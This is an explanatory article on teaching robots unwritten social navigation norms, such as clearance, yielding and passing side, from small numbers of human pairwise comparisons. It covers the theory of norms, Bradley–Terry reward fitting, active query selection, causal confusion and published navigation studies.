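# Learning unwritten social norms for robots from sparse human comparisons

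## What an unwritten norm is and what a comparison asks

Social robot navigation is the branch of robotics that deals with robots moving among people, such as delivery robots, museum guides and hospital carts. A typical problem arises when a delivery robot meets a pedestrian in a narrow corridor. No sign or law covers the meeting, but the pedestrian has fairly definite ideas about how it should go. She thinks the robot should keep some distance from her. If a parked trolley takes up half the width, she has a view on which of them should wait. She also wants to see early which side the robot will take, because otherwise she may step aside just as it moves the same way. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) calls the result the "reciprocal dance", in which the robot's move surprises the person, she reacts in a way its software did not predict,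 and the two dodge back and forth.

Three norms apply in this corridor. The first concerns distance, which engineers measure as clearance, the smallest distance between robot and person during the encounter. The second concerns yielding, which means letting the other go first where both cannot go at once. The third concerns legibility, which is how early and how surely an observer can tell the robot's goal from its movement. The pedestrian is a bystander, someone near the robot who neither owns nor uses it, so nobody has told her what it will do.

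Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACME*, a dataset of robot drives through crowds, that self-driving cars have lane markings, traffic lights and right-of-way laws to guide them. But hardly anyone writes down how close is too close in a corridor, which side to keep to or how to yield in a tight space. One way to teach a robot these unwritten norms is to show people two of its possible movements and ask which is better. Whether that works with only tens to a few thousand answers depends on what a norm is and what people are judging when they answer.

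### Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

A robot's trajectory is the path it takes, with its position and speed at each moment. Its policy is the rule or network by which it chooses its next movement. To arrive at a good policy, engineers need some measure of how good a trajectory is. Mavrogiannis and colleagues write the problem as a search for the trajectory τ that makes

c(τ) + λ · s(τ, τ′)

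as small as possible without touching a wall or a person. Here c is the robot's private cost, for instance its travel time. The social cost s depends on the robot's trajectory and on τ′, the predicted trajectories of everybody else, and λ sets how heavily it weighs. The survey leaves the content of s open because researchers are still working it out. Distance, yielding and legibility all have to go into that one term.

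For a long time engineers wrote this cost by hand, usually as a reward, which is a cost with its sign reversed. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training robots to cross crowds, reviews these rewards. Early ones gave points for arriving, took points off for collisions and uncomfortable closeness, and were zero the rest of the time, which left the robot little to learn from. Later ones gave points for every metre of progress towards the goal, but robots trained on them could behave short-sightedly. Rewards tailored to a particular scenario did better but took much manual work. Relying on a single hand-picked number is also risky. A fixed minimum distance may suit an open hall, but in a corridor too narrow to allow it, no permitted path remains and the robot stops, which roboticists call the "freezing robot" problem.

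Engineers can avoid hand-picking the numbers by using demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot, or walking, the way the robot should move. They train a policy to imitate the demonstrations or infer a reward that would explain them. Collecting demonstrations takes effort. Marpally and colleagues needed eight teams in five countries, with seven kinds of robot, to gather 29.35 hours of onboard recordings. Schaible, Ji and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoGuDiff* that imitation also tends to settle on one way of behaving, even though passing a group of people on either side can be equally acceptable.

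A more basic difficulty is that many norms are prohibitions, and people who obey a prohibition leave no trace of it in their behaviour. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives an example that fits the corridor: "do not stare at someone you pass by". Even a thousand recordings of people not staring would not show whether staring is forbidden or nobody wanted to stare.

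In a comparison, a person called a rater judges which of two trajectories is better. Engineers use many of these judgments to fit a reward model, a function that assigns a number to what the robot does. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater is more likely to prefer a trajectory the further its reward exceeds the other's. They then train the robot's policy against the reward model. Raters don't need skill with a joystick and never have to specify a distance in centimetres. The experimenter can also show them a forbidden movement next to a permitted one, whereas a set of good demonstrations contains only permitted movements.

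An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, whereas a few seconds of steering yield dozens of positions and speeds. Chen and colleagues considered human answers too costly and too subjective, so they had a program label the pairs instead. The program ranks a segment without a collision above one with a collision. If that rule doesn't decide the pair, it picks the segment with more progress towards the goal, with a small correction for time spent dangerously close to a pedestrian. This saves the raters' time, but the labels then contain only what the engineers had already written into the rules, so they are no better evidence of what people in a corridor expect than a hand-written reward.

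### Norms and their neighbours

An unwritten norm is a way of behaving that people in a place expect of each other without a law or posted rule. Bicchieri defines a rule as a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to this kind of situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (which she calls empirical expectations) and that enough others expect them to follow it, and are perhaps willing to punish a breach (normative expectations).

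In the trolley example, the pedestrian waits for the man already in the gap because she has seen people wait in such places and thinks he is counting on it. In a building where everybody barges through, she would no longer have that reason to wait. The definition depends on what people would do if they held certain beliefs, so a norm can exist even when few people follow it. A camera in a rush-hour station, for example, might mostly record people breaking a norm of waiting. The definition also ties a norm to a population, so a rule that holds in one building may not hold in the next.

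This conditional character separates norms from habits. Bicchieri's examples are brushing one's teeth and wearing a coat in a Pittsburgh winter. Everyone expects the coats, but the expectation has no bearing on anyone's decision to wear one, because the cold is reason enough. A personal preference is likewise independent of what others do. So is a moral rule, which people take to bind them whatever their neighbours get up to. (It seems fitting that Mavrogiannis and colleagues treat not hitting people as a hard limit on the search, outside the sum of costs that a robot may trade against each other.)

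Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, explains that a state lays down a legal rule explicitly, along with whom it binds and the penalty for breaking it, while social norms grow out of long interaction and rely on gossip, ridicule or praise. In practice, an engineer can look up a law but not an unwritten norm.

Conventions are harder to classify. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis analysed them as solutions to coordination problems, in which people gain by matching their actions and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition. Under this definition, everyone conforms to a convention and expects everyone else to. They have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and each wants everyone to conform so long as nearly everyone does. Some alternative must also have been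 able to serve as a convention instead, and all of this must be common knowledge.

Keeping to one side of a walkway is a clear example of an unwritten norm. According to Marpally and colleagues, people prefer the right in the United States, Spain and Germany, and the left in Singapore, Japan and India. Bicchieri uses the same example but calls it a descriptive norm, which people follow because others do, not because they feel obliged to. She also argues that breaking a convention in a large group mainly harms the person who breaks it, whereas breaking a social norm harms others. This distinction is less clear in a corridor, where a robot on the wrong side forces the pedestrian to sidestep. Bicchieri acknowledges that when only two parties have to coordinate, a deviation harms both and may be penalized.

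The other norms in the corridor fit Lewis's definition less well. Some of his critics, including Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor, object that it leaves out the "ought" in conventions; if people customarily stand a certain distance apart when they talk, it seems natural to say that they *should*. Yielding raises a different problem, because each party would rather go first. The economist Robert Sugden argued that a rule favouring whoever already holds the disputed thing can still become established. But it would not be a convention in Lewis's sense, because the people who follow it would be happier if everyone else gave way. The wide definition of an unwritten norm covers all these cases, provided that people hold each other to the behaviour. The differences between them still matter for learning. Safety and comfort may help a robot choose a decent clearance, but it needs information about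 the place to choose between left and right, because the mirror image of a safe pass is just as safe.

### The rater who likes the left

Suppose a rater lives in a town where people keep to the right when they pass each other, but she prefers passing on the left. She watches two clips that differ only in the side the robot takes, then reads the question "Which is better?"

If the rater answers from taste, she picks the left. Her answer is honest, and it would be useful to a robot that served only her at home, but it is wrong as evidence about the town's norm. Bicchieri's test of conditionality shows why. If the whole town switched sides tomorrow, her preference would stay the same, but her beliefs about where others will walk, and where they count on her to walk, would change.

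Some theorists define a norm by shared attitudes instead of by what people expect of one another. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets beside Bicchieri's, hold that a norm exists where many members of a group share an attitude in favour of a principle and many know that they share it. The rater's preference for the left is not a norm on this account either, because she does not think that people ought to keep to the left and the town does not share her preference.

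A recording of this rater's walk to work would have shown the norm better than her comparison did, which reflects her taste. When she walks, she keeps right like everyone else because otherwise she would bump into people. Comparisons can reveal prohibitions that recordings miss, but they can also miss norms that recordings capture, because someone judging clips on a screen faces no consequences for departing from local custom. One such rater among fifty does little harm. But if most of the raters live in Singapore or Japan and the robot works in Spain, it may learn to keep to the wrong side even though their answers agree closely.

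### Four conditions

Before a set of comparisons can teach a robot a norm, four conditions have to hold.

1. **The difference is visible in what the rater sees.** Otherwise her answer is a guess, or a judgement about something else. In a study for *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), 54 people chose among three or four paths that experts had drawn on a still image. Such a picture can show distance and side, but not a robot slowing down to let someone through.

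2. **The pairs vary the norm separately from other things.** If the robot that waits is also, in every pair, the robot that stays further away, the answers cannot reveal which of the two people liked. Schaible and colleagues respect the same principle with computer-generated demonstrations. Their planner has separate settings for distance, passing side, yielding and deference to groups, and each training example moves only one of them away from zero.

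3. **The reward model can express the norm.** No number of answers will teach a distinction that the model has no means of representing. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) describes each simulated encounter by five quantities: clearance, how far the robot makes pedestrians deviate, progress towards the goal, smoothness and collisions. With pedestrians who have no favourite side, a pass on the left and its mirror image on the right score the same on all five, so a reward built from them could never contain a keep-right norm. The assumed form of the preference matters as well. That study compares learners that take raters to weigh outcomes by plain averages with learners that allow for distorted attitudes to risk.

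4. **The answers reflect what the people present expect.** This is where the rater who likes the left goes wrong, and the wording of the question can push her there. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* asked participants for the path that matched their own daily walking preference "while respecting social norms", which leaves her to decide which half of the instruction wins. The expectations must also concern robots. People may not want from a machine on wheels exactly what they want from each other.

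Experimental economists have a method that comes closer to measuring the norm. In a 2013 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Krupka and Weber had participants rate how socially appropriate various actions were, and rewarded them for matching the most common answer in the group. This reward gives the rater who likes the left a reason to choose the right. The ratings also predicted how other participants behaved. But people can misjudge each other. In the early 1970s, landlords in Oregon all said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Bicchieri argues that such mistakes help norms survive, because people will keep up a practice that most of them privately dislike if each believes the others want it. A robot trained on answers collected this way would learn that practice too.

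## How a robot turns comparisons into a reward

Even when the four conditions hold, engineers still have to turn answers like "the second one" into changes in how the robot moves. They usually work in a loop. The robot's current policy, often running in a simulator, generates the pairs that raters compare. Engineers use the answers to improve the reward model and the policy, and the new policy generates the next pairs.

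### From an answer to a number

The robot could pass the pedestrian in the corridor at a distance of 0.6 m in 10 seconds (pass A) or at 1.2 m in 12 seconds (pass B). If a rater's judgments follow a reward that gives 3 points per metre of clearance and takes off half a point per second, pass A scores 1.8 − 5 = −3.2 and pass B scores 3.6 − 6 = −2.4, which is 0.8 points higher.

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns this lead into a probability:

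P(B preferred to A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(B) − R(A))))

If B's reward is 0.8 higher than A's, the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that the rater picks B. A lead of zero gives 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so adding ten points to every trajectory would change no prediction. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) removes this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one arbitrary trajectory at zero. Doubling both weights, however, raises B's lead from 0.8 to 1.6 and the probability to 0.83, so the size of the weights also reflects how consistently the rater answers.

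Nobody knows the weights in advance. Engineers start from a guess and adjust it to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

L = −Σ [ y · log P(B preferred to A) + (1 − y) · log P(A preferred to B) ]

The sum runs over all answered pairs, and y is 1 where the rater chose B and 0 where she chose A. With the weights above, the answer "B" adds 0.37 to the loss and the answer "A" adds 1.17, so an answer to which the model gave a low probability has a larger effect on the weights. A single answer can't determine the weights, because after one "B" the loss keeps shrinking as the weight on clearance grows and never reaches a minimum. Engineers therefore need to limit the weights. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing questions, restricts the weight vector to a length of at most 1.

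A neural network can replace the weighted sum of quantities that an engineer has picked. In *EnQuery*, de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024) fit a network that assigns a number to each moment of a drive, based on the positions of the goal and the person, the laser scanner's readings and the robot's velocity command. Adding up these numbers gives the trajectory's reward. Engineers then don't have to name features, but a sum over moments can only approximate clearance, because clearance is the *smallest* distance during an encounter.

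Engineers then train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the policy so that the robot collects more reward. De Heuvel and colleagues start with a policy that already reaches its goal and avoids collisions. They blend the learned reward R̂ with the reward r that produced this policy:

r* = 0.06 · R̂ + 0.94 · r

They also save driving time by recomputing the rewards of drives already in storage, so the robot does not have to explore again.

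### What one answer is worth

Loss minimisation yields one set of weights and leaves open how far to trust it. A Bayesian calculation keeps several candidates in play and shifts probability among them after each answer:

P(weights | answer) ∝ P(answer | weights) · P(weights)

In the corridor example, suppose the engineers know the penalty for time but think the weight on clearance is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5 points per metre.

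| Points per metre | Lead of B | Chance of answer "B" | Probability after "B" | Probability after "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

The answer "B" makes the low weight less likely but leaves it well in the running, because a rater with that weight would still say "B" four times in ten. To measure how much such a question teaches on average, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use the information gain:

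I = H(answer) − average over weights of H(answer | weights)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how unsure the engineers are of the rater's answer, and the second measures how unsure they would still be if they knew the rater's weights. Here the terms are about 0.93 and 0.80, so the question would give them about 0.13 bits of information on average. A question with two possible answers can give at most 1 bit, and only if the engineers have no idea what the rater will say and she has no doubt.

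Identifying which of three equally likely values a weight has takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. At 0.13 bits per answer, near-certainty about that weight would require more than a dozen answers, and in practice still more, because later answers partly repeat information from earlier ones. A reward with five weights, each at one of ten levels, has 100,000 possible settings, so identifying one takes 16.6 bits. Seventeen flawless answers could in principle be enough, but at 0.13 bits each it would take at least 128.

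### Choosing the next pair

Engineers can learn more from a comparison by choosing a different pair. Suppose pass C has a clearance of 0.5 m and takes 10 seconds, while pass D has a clearance of 1.5 m and takes 16 seconds. A rater with a weight of 1 would probably choose C, one with a weight of 5 would probably choose D, and one with a weight of 3 would be equally likely to choose either. The answer provides about 0.32 bits of information on average, well over twice as much as comparing A with B. Searching for such pairs is called active query selection.

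Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used a program to construct pairs of trajectories for a simulated car. The program looked for the pair whose comparison would remove the most "volume" from the space of possible rewards, meaning the most probability before the remainder is rescaled to total 1. This method converged on the desired reward faster than methods that did not select their questions or did not construct new trajectories for them.

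Two years later, Bıyık and colleagues proved that this measure gives its highest possible score to a question that compares two identical clips. Every candidate weight then predicts a fifty-fifty answer, so either answer removes half the probability from each weight, which is the most a two-way question can remove on average. Scaling the remaining probabilities back up returns them to their original values, so the robot learns nothing. In the corridor example, comparing A with B removes about 0.45 on average, so two copies of the same clip would score higher. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the method had worked in practice because the search usually got stuck before finding the highest-scoring question.

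Even when the clips differ, the program may choose pairs that a person can barely tell apart, such as a robot reaching for a plate at 4.9 and at 5.1 metres per second. Information gain avoids this because its second term lowers the value of any question that the rater would find hard, and a pair of identical clips has a gain of zero.

In their user studies, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person received 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. For the two simulated tasks, they also saw the behaviour each method's learned weights produced, and significantly preferred the behaviour from information gain. Bıyık later wrote in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight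 Human Feedback* that information gain improved data efficiency tenfold over the baselines of the time, including volume removal.

*Asking Easy Questions* also lets the rater say "about equal". The formula then contains a threshold δ, the smallest difference that she notices:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

The formula for A is the same with the rewards swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, the rater in the corridor example chooses B with probability 0.45, A with 0.14 and "about equal" with 0.41. In simulations, offering this option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. The same work also gives a rule for stopping if engineers can express a question's burden in the same units as its information. They should stop once every remaining question's burden exceeds the information it would provide.

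### Making the pairs differ

Choosing a good pair requires a varied supply of trajectories. Many trained policies are deterministic, so they always move the same way in the same situation and offer only one route between two points. A common workaround is to cut short segments from drives in randomly generated scenes. But then the rater may be comparing a robot near a person with a robot near a crate, which makes it hard to know what her preference is based on.

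De Heuvel and colleagues train four policies for the same task instead. A term in the training loss penalises the policies for choosing similar velocities in the same situation, and it weakens as the robot nears its goal. The four policies produce different routes between the same two points, varying in which side of an obstacle they pass and how far they keep from the person. They were almost as reliable as a single policy trained without the term, reaching the goal in 91% of trials on average, compared with 94%.

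The answers came from a program that always chose the trajectory with the greater minimum distance to the person. After 15 answers, the robot retrained with *EnQuery* kept an average minimum distance of 3.2 m, compared with 2.5 m for the method that uses random segments and 1.2 m before any answers. After 60 answers, *EnQuery*'s distance had fallen to 2.1 m, while the segment method's had reached 2.7 m. From 18 questions onwards, the segment method's reward model also predicted answers to its own kind of question more accurately. *EnQuery*'s advantage is therefore in the first dozen or so answers. The experiment also provides little evidence of how much distance people want, because the program preferred more distance however far away the robot already was.

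Tung and colleagues change the scene as well as the route. Their program draws several candidate rewards from the current probabilities and finds the best trajectory for each. It then searches for a scene in which these trajectories differ. For a delivery robot, it might turn a stretch of grass into gravel to find out whether a person dislikes grass or just long routes. The two nested searches require a lot of computation.

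The researchers tested the method with 25 participants, who gave six answers per task for each of three methods. In the navigation task, participants saw routes through a street network and were asked to follow a given preference for avoiding asphalt roads, so the researchers could compare the learned reward with a known one. The median correlation between the two was 0.78, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for the other methods. Terrain is a much easier subject than a norm, though, because a map shows where the asphalt is and participants didn't have to consider what other people expected.

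### How few answers are enough

"Sparse" has meant different numbers of comparisons in different studies. Tung and colleagues' participants gave six answers per task to fit a few weights, and Bıyık and colleagues used 15 per method. De Heuvel and colleagues fit a neural network with 15 to 60 answers, although *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression* says neural networks usually need tens of thousands. So few were enough for de Heuvel and colleagues because the simulated rater's answers depended on a single quantity and were always consistent, and because the robot could already drive.

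Engineers can reduce the number of answers a robot needs in several ways, all of which bring in information from elsewhere. The simplest is to fit few parameters. A weighted sum of five features needs few answers, but it can only express preferences about those features. As a compromise, Bıyık and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar trajectories have similar rewards and can therefore fit curves that a weighted sum cannot. It could learn, for instance, that the second metre of clearance matters less than the first.

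Another way is to start with better prior probabilities. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) use demonstrations to roughly narrow down the possible rewards, then refine the result with comparisons. If recordings of people walking ruled out a weight of 1 in the corridor example, the uncertainty would drop from 1.58 bits to 1 bit before anyone answered a question.

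Pretraining lets a robot learn partly from data that is easier to get. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first trains a network on pairs of trajectories with descriptions such as "move faster". These describe how the two trajectories differ without saying which is better, so the same data can serve users with opposite preferences. A user then watches a single trajectory and says what to change. In user studies, this method scored 23.9% higher than comparisons in subjective ratings and was 11.3% more time-efficient. However, its benefit depends on what the pretraining data covers. If no description mentions giving way, the network may have no useful representation of it.

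### Where the fit goes wrong

A reward model can predict nearly every answer and still be wrong, most simply because two features always vary together. Suppose that in every pair in the corridor study, one path gives 0.6 m more clearance but takes 2 seconds longer, as B does compared with A. Weights of 3 per metre and −0.5 per second give B a lead of 0.8, and so do weights of 5 and −1.1. The two rewards predict the same answer to every question of this kind, so collecting more answers can't distinguish them. But for a detour that adds 0.6 m of clearance and 3 seconds, the first reward gives +0.3 and the second gives −0.3. Distinguishing them requires a pair with a different ratio of added clearance to added time.

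With a neural network, engineers may not know which features are correlated. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used simulated scenes with two cubes, in which the better trajectory was always the one that handled the larger cube. In the training scenes for the picking task, the larger cube was always red. A Bradley–Terry reward model working from images then predicted 83% of the answers correctly in new scenes of the same kind. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 17%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because it relied mostly on colour.

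Hwang and colleagues raised the number of answers from 200 to 2,000 per task in a version that used object positions and similar data instead of images, but the standard methods improved only marginally. Adding a stated reason, in this case "the cube is larger", did help. Their method splits the network's representation of a trajectory into a part that lies along the direction of the reason and a remainder, and trains the model to account for the choice using the first part. With images and a mixture of four tasks, in two of which the larger cube was blue, accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task was 96% with reasons and 53% without them. A computer generated both the answers and the reasons, and real raters may give vaguer reasons or wrong ones.

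Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, address the same ambiguity in corrections, where a person shows a robot arm what it should have done. Dragging the arm away from a laptop also changes its posture and the length of its path, so they keep the robot's motion fixed and move the objects. Only the moved object can then explain the edit. In a scene with a laptop and a harmless cup side by side, none of their models learned from corrections to the arm that the laptop mattered, but one learned it from edits to the scene. The researchers made all the edits themselves, but the principle also applies to comparisons. If the same pass is replayed with the pedestrian standing somewhere else, the robot's speed and smoothness cannot explain the person's answer.

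The fit can fail even when two features are only partly correlated. In *causal confusion*, a reward model relies on a cue that tends to accompany what people like, even though the data contain some evidence against it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. Their program generated 52,326 comparisons per task from a known reward, far more than any study of corridor manners could realistically collect.

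In the feeding task, nearly all the spoons in the training data approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference in position between spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both measures rank positions the same way while the spoon is in front of the face. Past the mouth, the signed difference keeps shrinking, so the reward is highest when the spoon is behind the patient's head. A corridor robot trained only on passes on one side could make the same mistake and learn that further to the right is always better.

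Irrelevant inputs lowered performance. In the reaching task, joint speeds correlated slightly with success, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number of such distractors the researchers left in. Missing inputs also lowered performance. When the feeding model's inputs left out the food itself, the success rate dropped from 97% to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

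Errors of this kind can stay hidden until someone trains a policy on the reward. Training is a search for high reward, so it tends to find the places where the reward is too high. Tien and colleagues' reward models predicted 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons correctly, yet the resulting policies mostly failed:

| Task | Correct predictions | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
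|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun at high speed. The search had worked, because the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one in all three tasks. The held-out comparisons could not reveal the problem because they came from the same kinds of movement as the training data, hardly any of which involved a spinning arm. Noise in the answers also made the policies worse, while prediction accuracy stayed high.

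The weights from the corridor example would have the same problem. They give 3 points for every metre of clearance, which may be reasonable between 0.6 m and 1.2 m, but no rater asked for the behaviour this produces at larger distances. In a large hall, a robot with these weights would add 30 seconds to its journey to pass someone at 8 m instead of 1.2 m, because it would gain 20.4 points for the extra clearance and lose only 15 for the delay.

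The natural remedy is to show raters the policy's behaviour once it starts making huge detours, and use their answers to correct the reward where it is wrong. Tien and colleagues consider such repeated questioning promising, though they explored it only briefly. They also tried penalising the policy for straying from the training data, which made performance even worse. Without a test of the robot's actual driving, a reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' answers gives little evidence of how the robot will behave.

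### When a rare collision looms large

So far the rater has compared fixed clips, whose outcome she can see. In a real pass the outcome is uncertain, since the pedestrian may hold her course, slow down or step into the robot's way. The usual approach is to average the rewards of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which economists call expected utility. But people tend to give rare disasters more weight than their probability warrants, and to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described both tendencies in prospect theory.

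*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* tests what happens when the learner ignores them. In simulated corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces, the robot has seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and the simulator plays out each action 50 times. The prospect-theory raters then distort the probabilities with the function

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

With γ = 0.69, Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for losses, a collision in one run out of fifty counts as if its probability were about 8% instead of 2%. Losses also count 2.25 times as much as gains. A second group of raters has stronger distortions. All the raters are synthetic, so the study shows what would follow if people judged robots this way but doesn't test whether they do.

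Its measure is action regret, the value lost when the learned model picks a different action from the one the rater's true model would pick. With prospect-theory raters, a learner that also fitted the distortions had substantially lower regret than the expected-utility learner, and its regret fell steadily as comparisons accumulated. With raters who did average their outcomes, the expected-utility learner had lower regret, because the other learner used up answers estimating extra parameters for distortions these raters didn't have.

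The mistake matters because an expected-utility learner can explain a cautious answer only through the reward weights. If a rater rejects a pass because of a 2% chance of collision, the learner may infer that she dislikes collisions several times more than she does, or that she wants much more clearance. More answers from her would only increase its confidence in the wrong weights. Both learners also assume that all the answers reflect a single reward, which fails when raters come from groups with opposite customs.

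## Navigation systems trained on comparisons

Researchers developed most of the methods above using robot arms, simulated cars and scripted raters. Fewer have used human answers to change how a robot drives among people. Their studies differ widely in their participants and questions. Some researchers used the answers to fit a whole reward, while others adjusted only a few settings.

### A reward from 1,500 answers

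Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, trained a robot to cross simulated crowds with a method they call FAPL. The reward came from a neural network fitted to 1,500 comparisons from ten raters, all of them students or professionals in robotics. The network replaced the usual hand-written reward, which gives 1 point for reaching the goal and deducts 0.25 for a collision and up to 0.1 for coming within 0.2 m of a person.

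An untrained robot moves more or less at random, so raters have little basis for preferring one clip of it over another. The researchers therefore first let the robot explore for 3,000 episodes, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar situations. They also steered the simulated robot with a keyboard to record 500 demonstrations. Clips from both sources went into the same pool, and raters could prefer either, so the researchers' own driving was not assumed to be good. A program then picked the pairs for which the reward model's prediction was closest to fifty-fifty. Unlike information gain, this rule does not avoid pairs that a person can barely tell apart.

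The main test measured how much of the time the robot spent within 0.3 m of a person, over 500 new scenes for each crowd size:

| Method | 5 people | 10 people | 15 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAPL | 1.8% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 1,500 answers, no exploration or demonstrations | 2.9% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| SARL (hand-written reward) | 13.7% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| RGL (hand-written reward) | 28.8% | 35.4% | 47.4% |

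Most of the improvement came with the comparisons, since the version without exploration or demonstrations was already far ahead of both older methods. FAPL's additional distance added one to two seconds per trip compared with that version. The gap to the older methods is harder to interpret, because their reward penalised closeness only below 0.2 m while the test counted everything below 0.3 m. A robot trained with that reward could pass people at 0.25 m without penalty, but the test would count it as too close. The researchers also made the simulated pedestrians avoid one another but not react to the robot, so that it would not learn to force people aside.

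Ten people, with an average age of 22, then walked with a real robot in an open space of about 23 by 16 metres. They tried FAPL, SARL, and the version of FAPL without exploration or demonstrations, not knowing which one was controlling the robot. Participants who had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 m of the robot rated FAPL clearly higher for comfort and naturalness. The others, who had little to judge, mostly gave all three a middling score for comfort. In interviews, people liked that FAPL turned aside early and disliked the sudden stops of the other two. Some of those stops may have come from a safeguard the researchers had added, which halted the robot whenever its policy output a turn of more than 90 degrees.

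This is decent evidence that comparisons can produce a robot that a few young people find pleasant to walk near, but weaker evidence that the robot learned a norm. The raters were roboticists, and the open space had room to detour, so no one had to decide who should wait.

### Tuning a few settings

Choi, Dance and colleagues at the South Korean company Naver Labs used comparisons to tune a café robot in *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference* (2020), two years before Wang and colleagues described their own work as the first to use active preference learning for socially aware navigation. Choi's team needed only 100 answers because they adjusted seven numbers instead of learning a reward from scratch. Four of the numbers limit how fast the robot drives, turns and accelerates. The other three set the penalty for a collision or emergency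 stop, the shortest acceptable time to a collision with another moving agent, and the penalty for falling below that time.

They trained a single policy under randomly drawn settings and gave it those settings as an input, so it could change its style without retraining. They then had to find good settings. A Bayesian neural network estimated how much raters would like each candidate setting and how uncertain that estimate was. Each pair shown to raters had one candidate from those with the highest estimates and one from those with the highest sum of estimate and uncertainty, so raters could also see settings about which little was known.

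The raters were five colleagues: three robotics researchers and two user-experience designers. Before answering, they agreed that a robot delivering drinks should move at about walking speed, keep its distance and not change direction too often. The winning settings had a top speed of 1.04 m/s and penalised the robot whenever a collision was less than about 3.5 seconds away. The same five raters preferred these settings to random ones in 27 of 30 simulated pairs and in 28 of 30 pairs of videos from a real café.

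Random settings are a weak baseline, since they included top speeds as low as 0.33 m/s and robots with no penalty for near-misses. Raters also found speed and distance hard to judge in the simulator, so Choi and colleagues displayed the figures next to the clips, and some answers may have been based on the figures rather than the robot's movement. It is reassuring that the result held for the café videos, which did not show the figures. However, no café customers took part, so the study shows only that a small team can train a robot to behave in ways the team has agreed on.

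Keselman, Shih and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences*, present SortCMA, a method that doesn't use a reward model. It draws a batch of settings from a bell-shaped distribution and runs the robot with each. A person then sorts the runs from best to worst by comparing them two at a time. The program moves the distribution towards the settings that ranked highest, reshapes it to search in promising directions, and draws the next batch. In tests on standard mathematical functions, the search still approached the optimum when a quarter of the answers were wrong.

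The researchers tuned the twelve parameters of a "social forces" planner, which treats pedestrians and obstacles as if they pushed the robot away. Their four scenes replayed the recorded paths of real pedestrians. For each scene they wrote down a goal in advance, such as waiting to cross and going behind people where possible, and then chose whichever of two clips came closer to it. If the clips looked the same, the person comparing them could leave the choice to a hand-written formula that scored factors such as travel time and distance from pedestrians. In later rounds, this formula supplied nearly half of the supposedly human answers.

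An online survey of people in the United States compared SortCMA's settings with the planner's defaults, settings optimised for the formula, and settings from an earlier method that fits a reward to comparisons. The analysis includes the 113 of 150 participants who rarely or never skipped the end of a video. They rated each robot individually for competence and for how wary it made them, and SortCMA's settings scored best or within one standard error of the best in all four scenes.

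The rankings were less favorable to SortCMA. Where the robot had to cut across a stream of pedestrians, 68% of participants ranked SortCMA above the formula's settings and 81% ranked it above the defaults. But 81% preferred the defaults to SortCMA in one of the two dense crowds, and 69% did in the other. Keselman and colleagues conclude that the people surveyed broadly liked the results but did not share the tuner's preferences.

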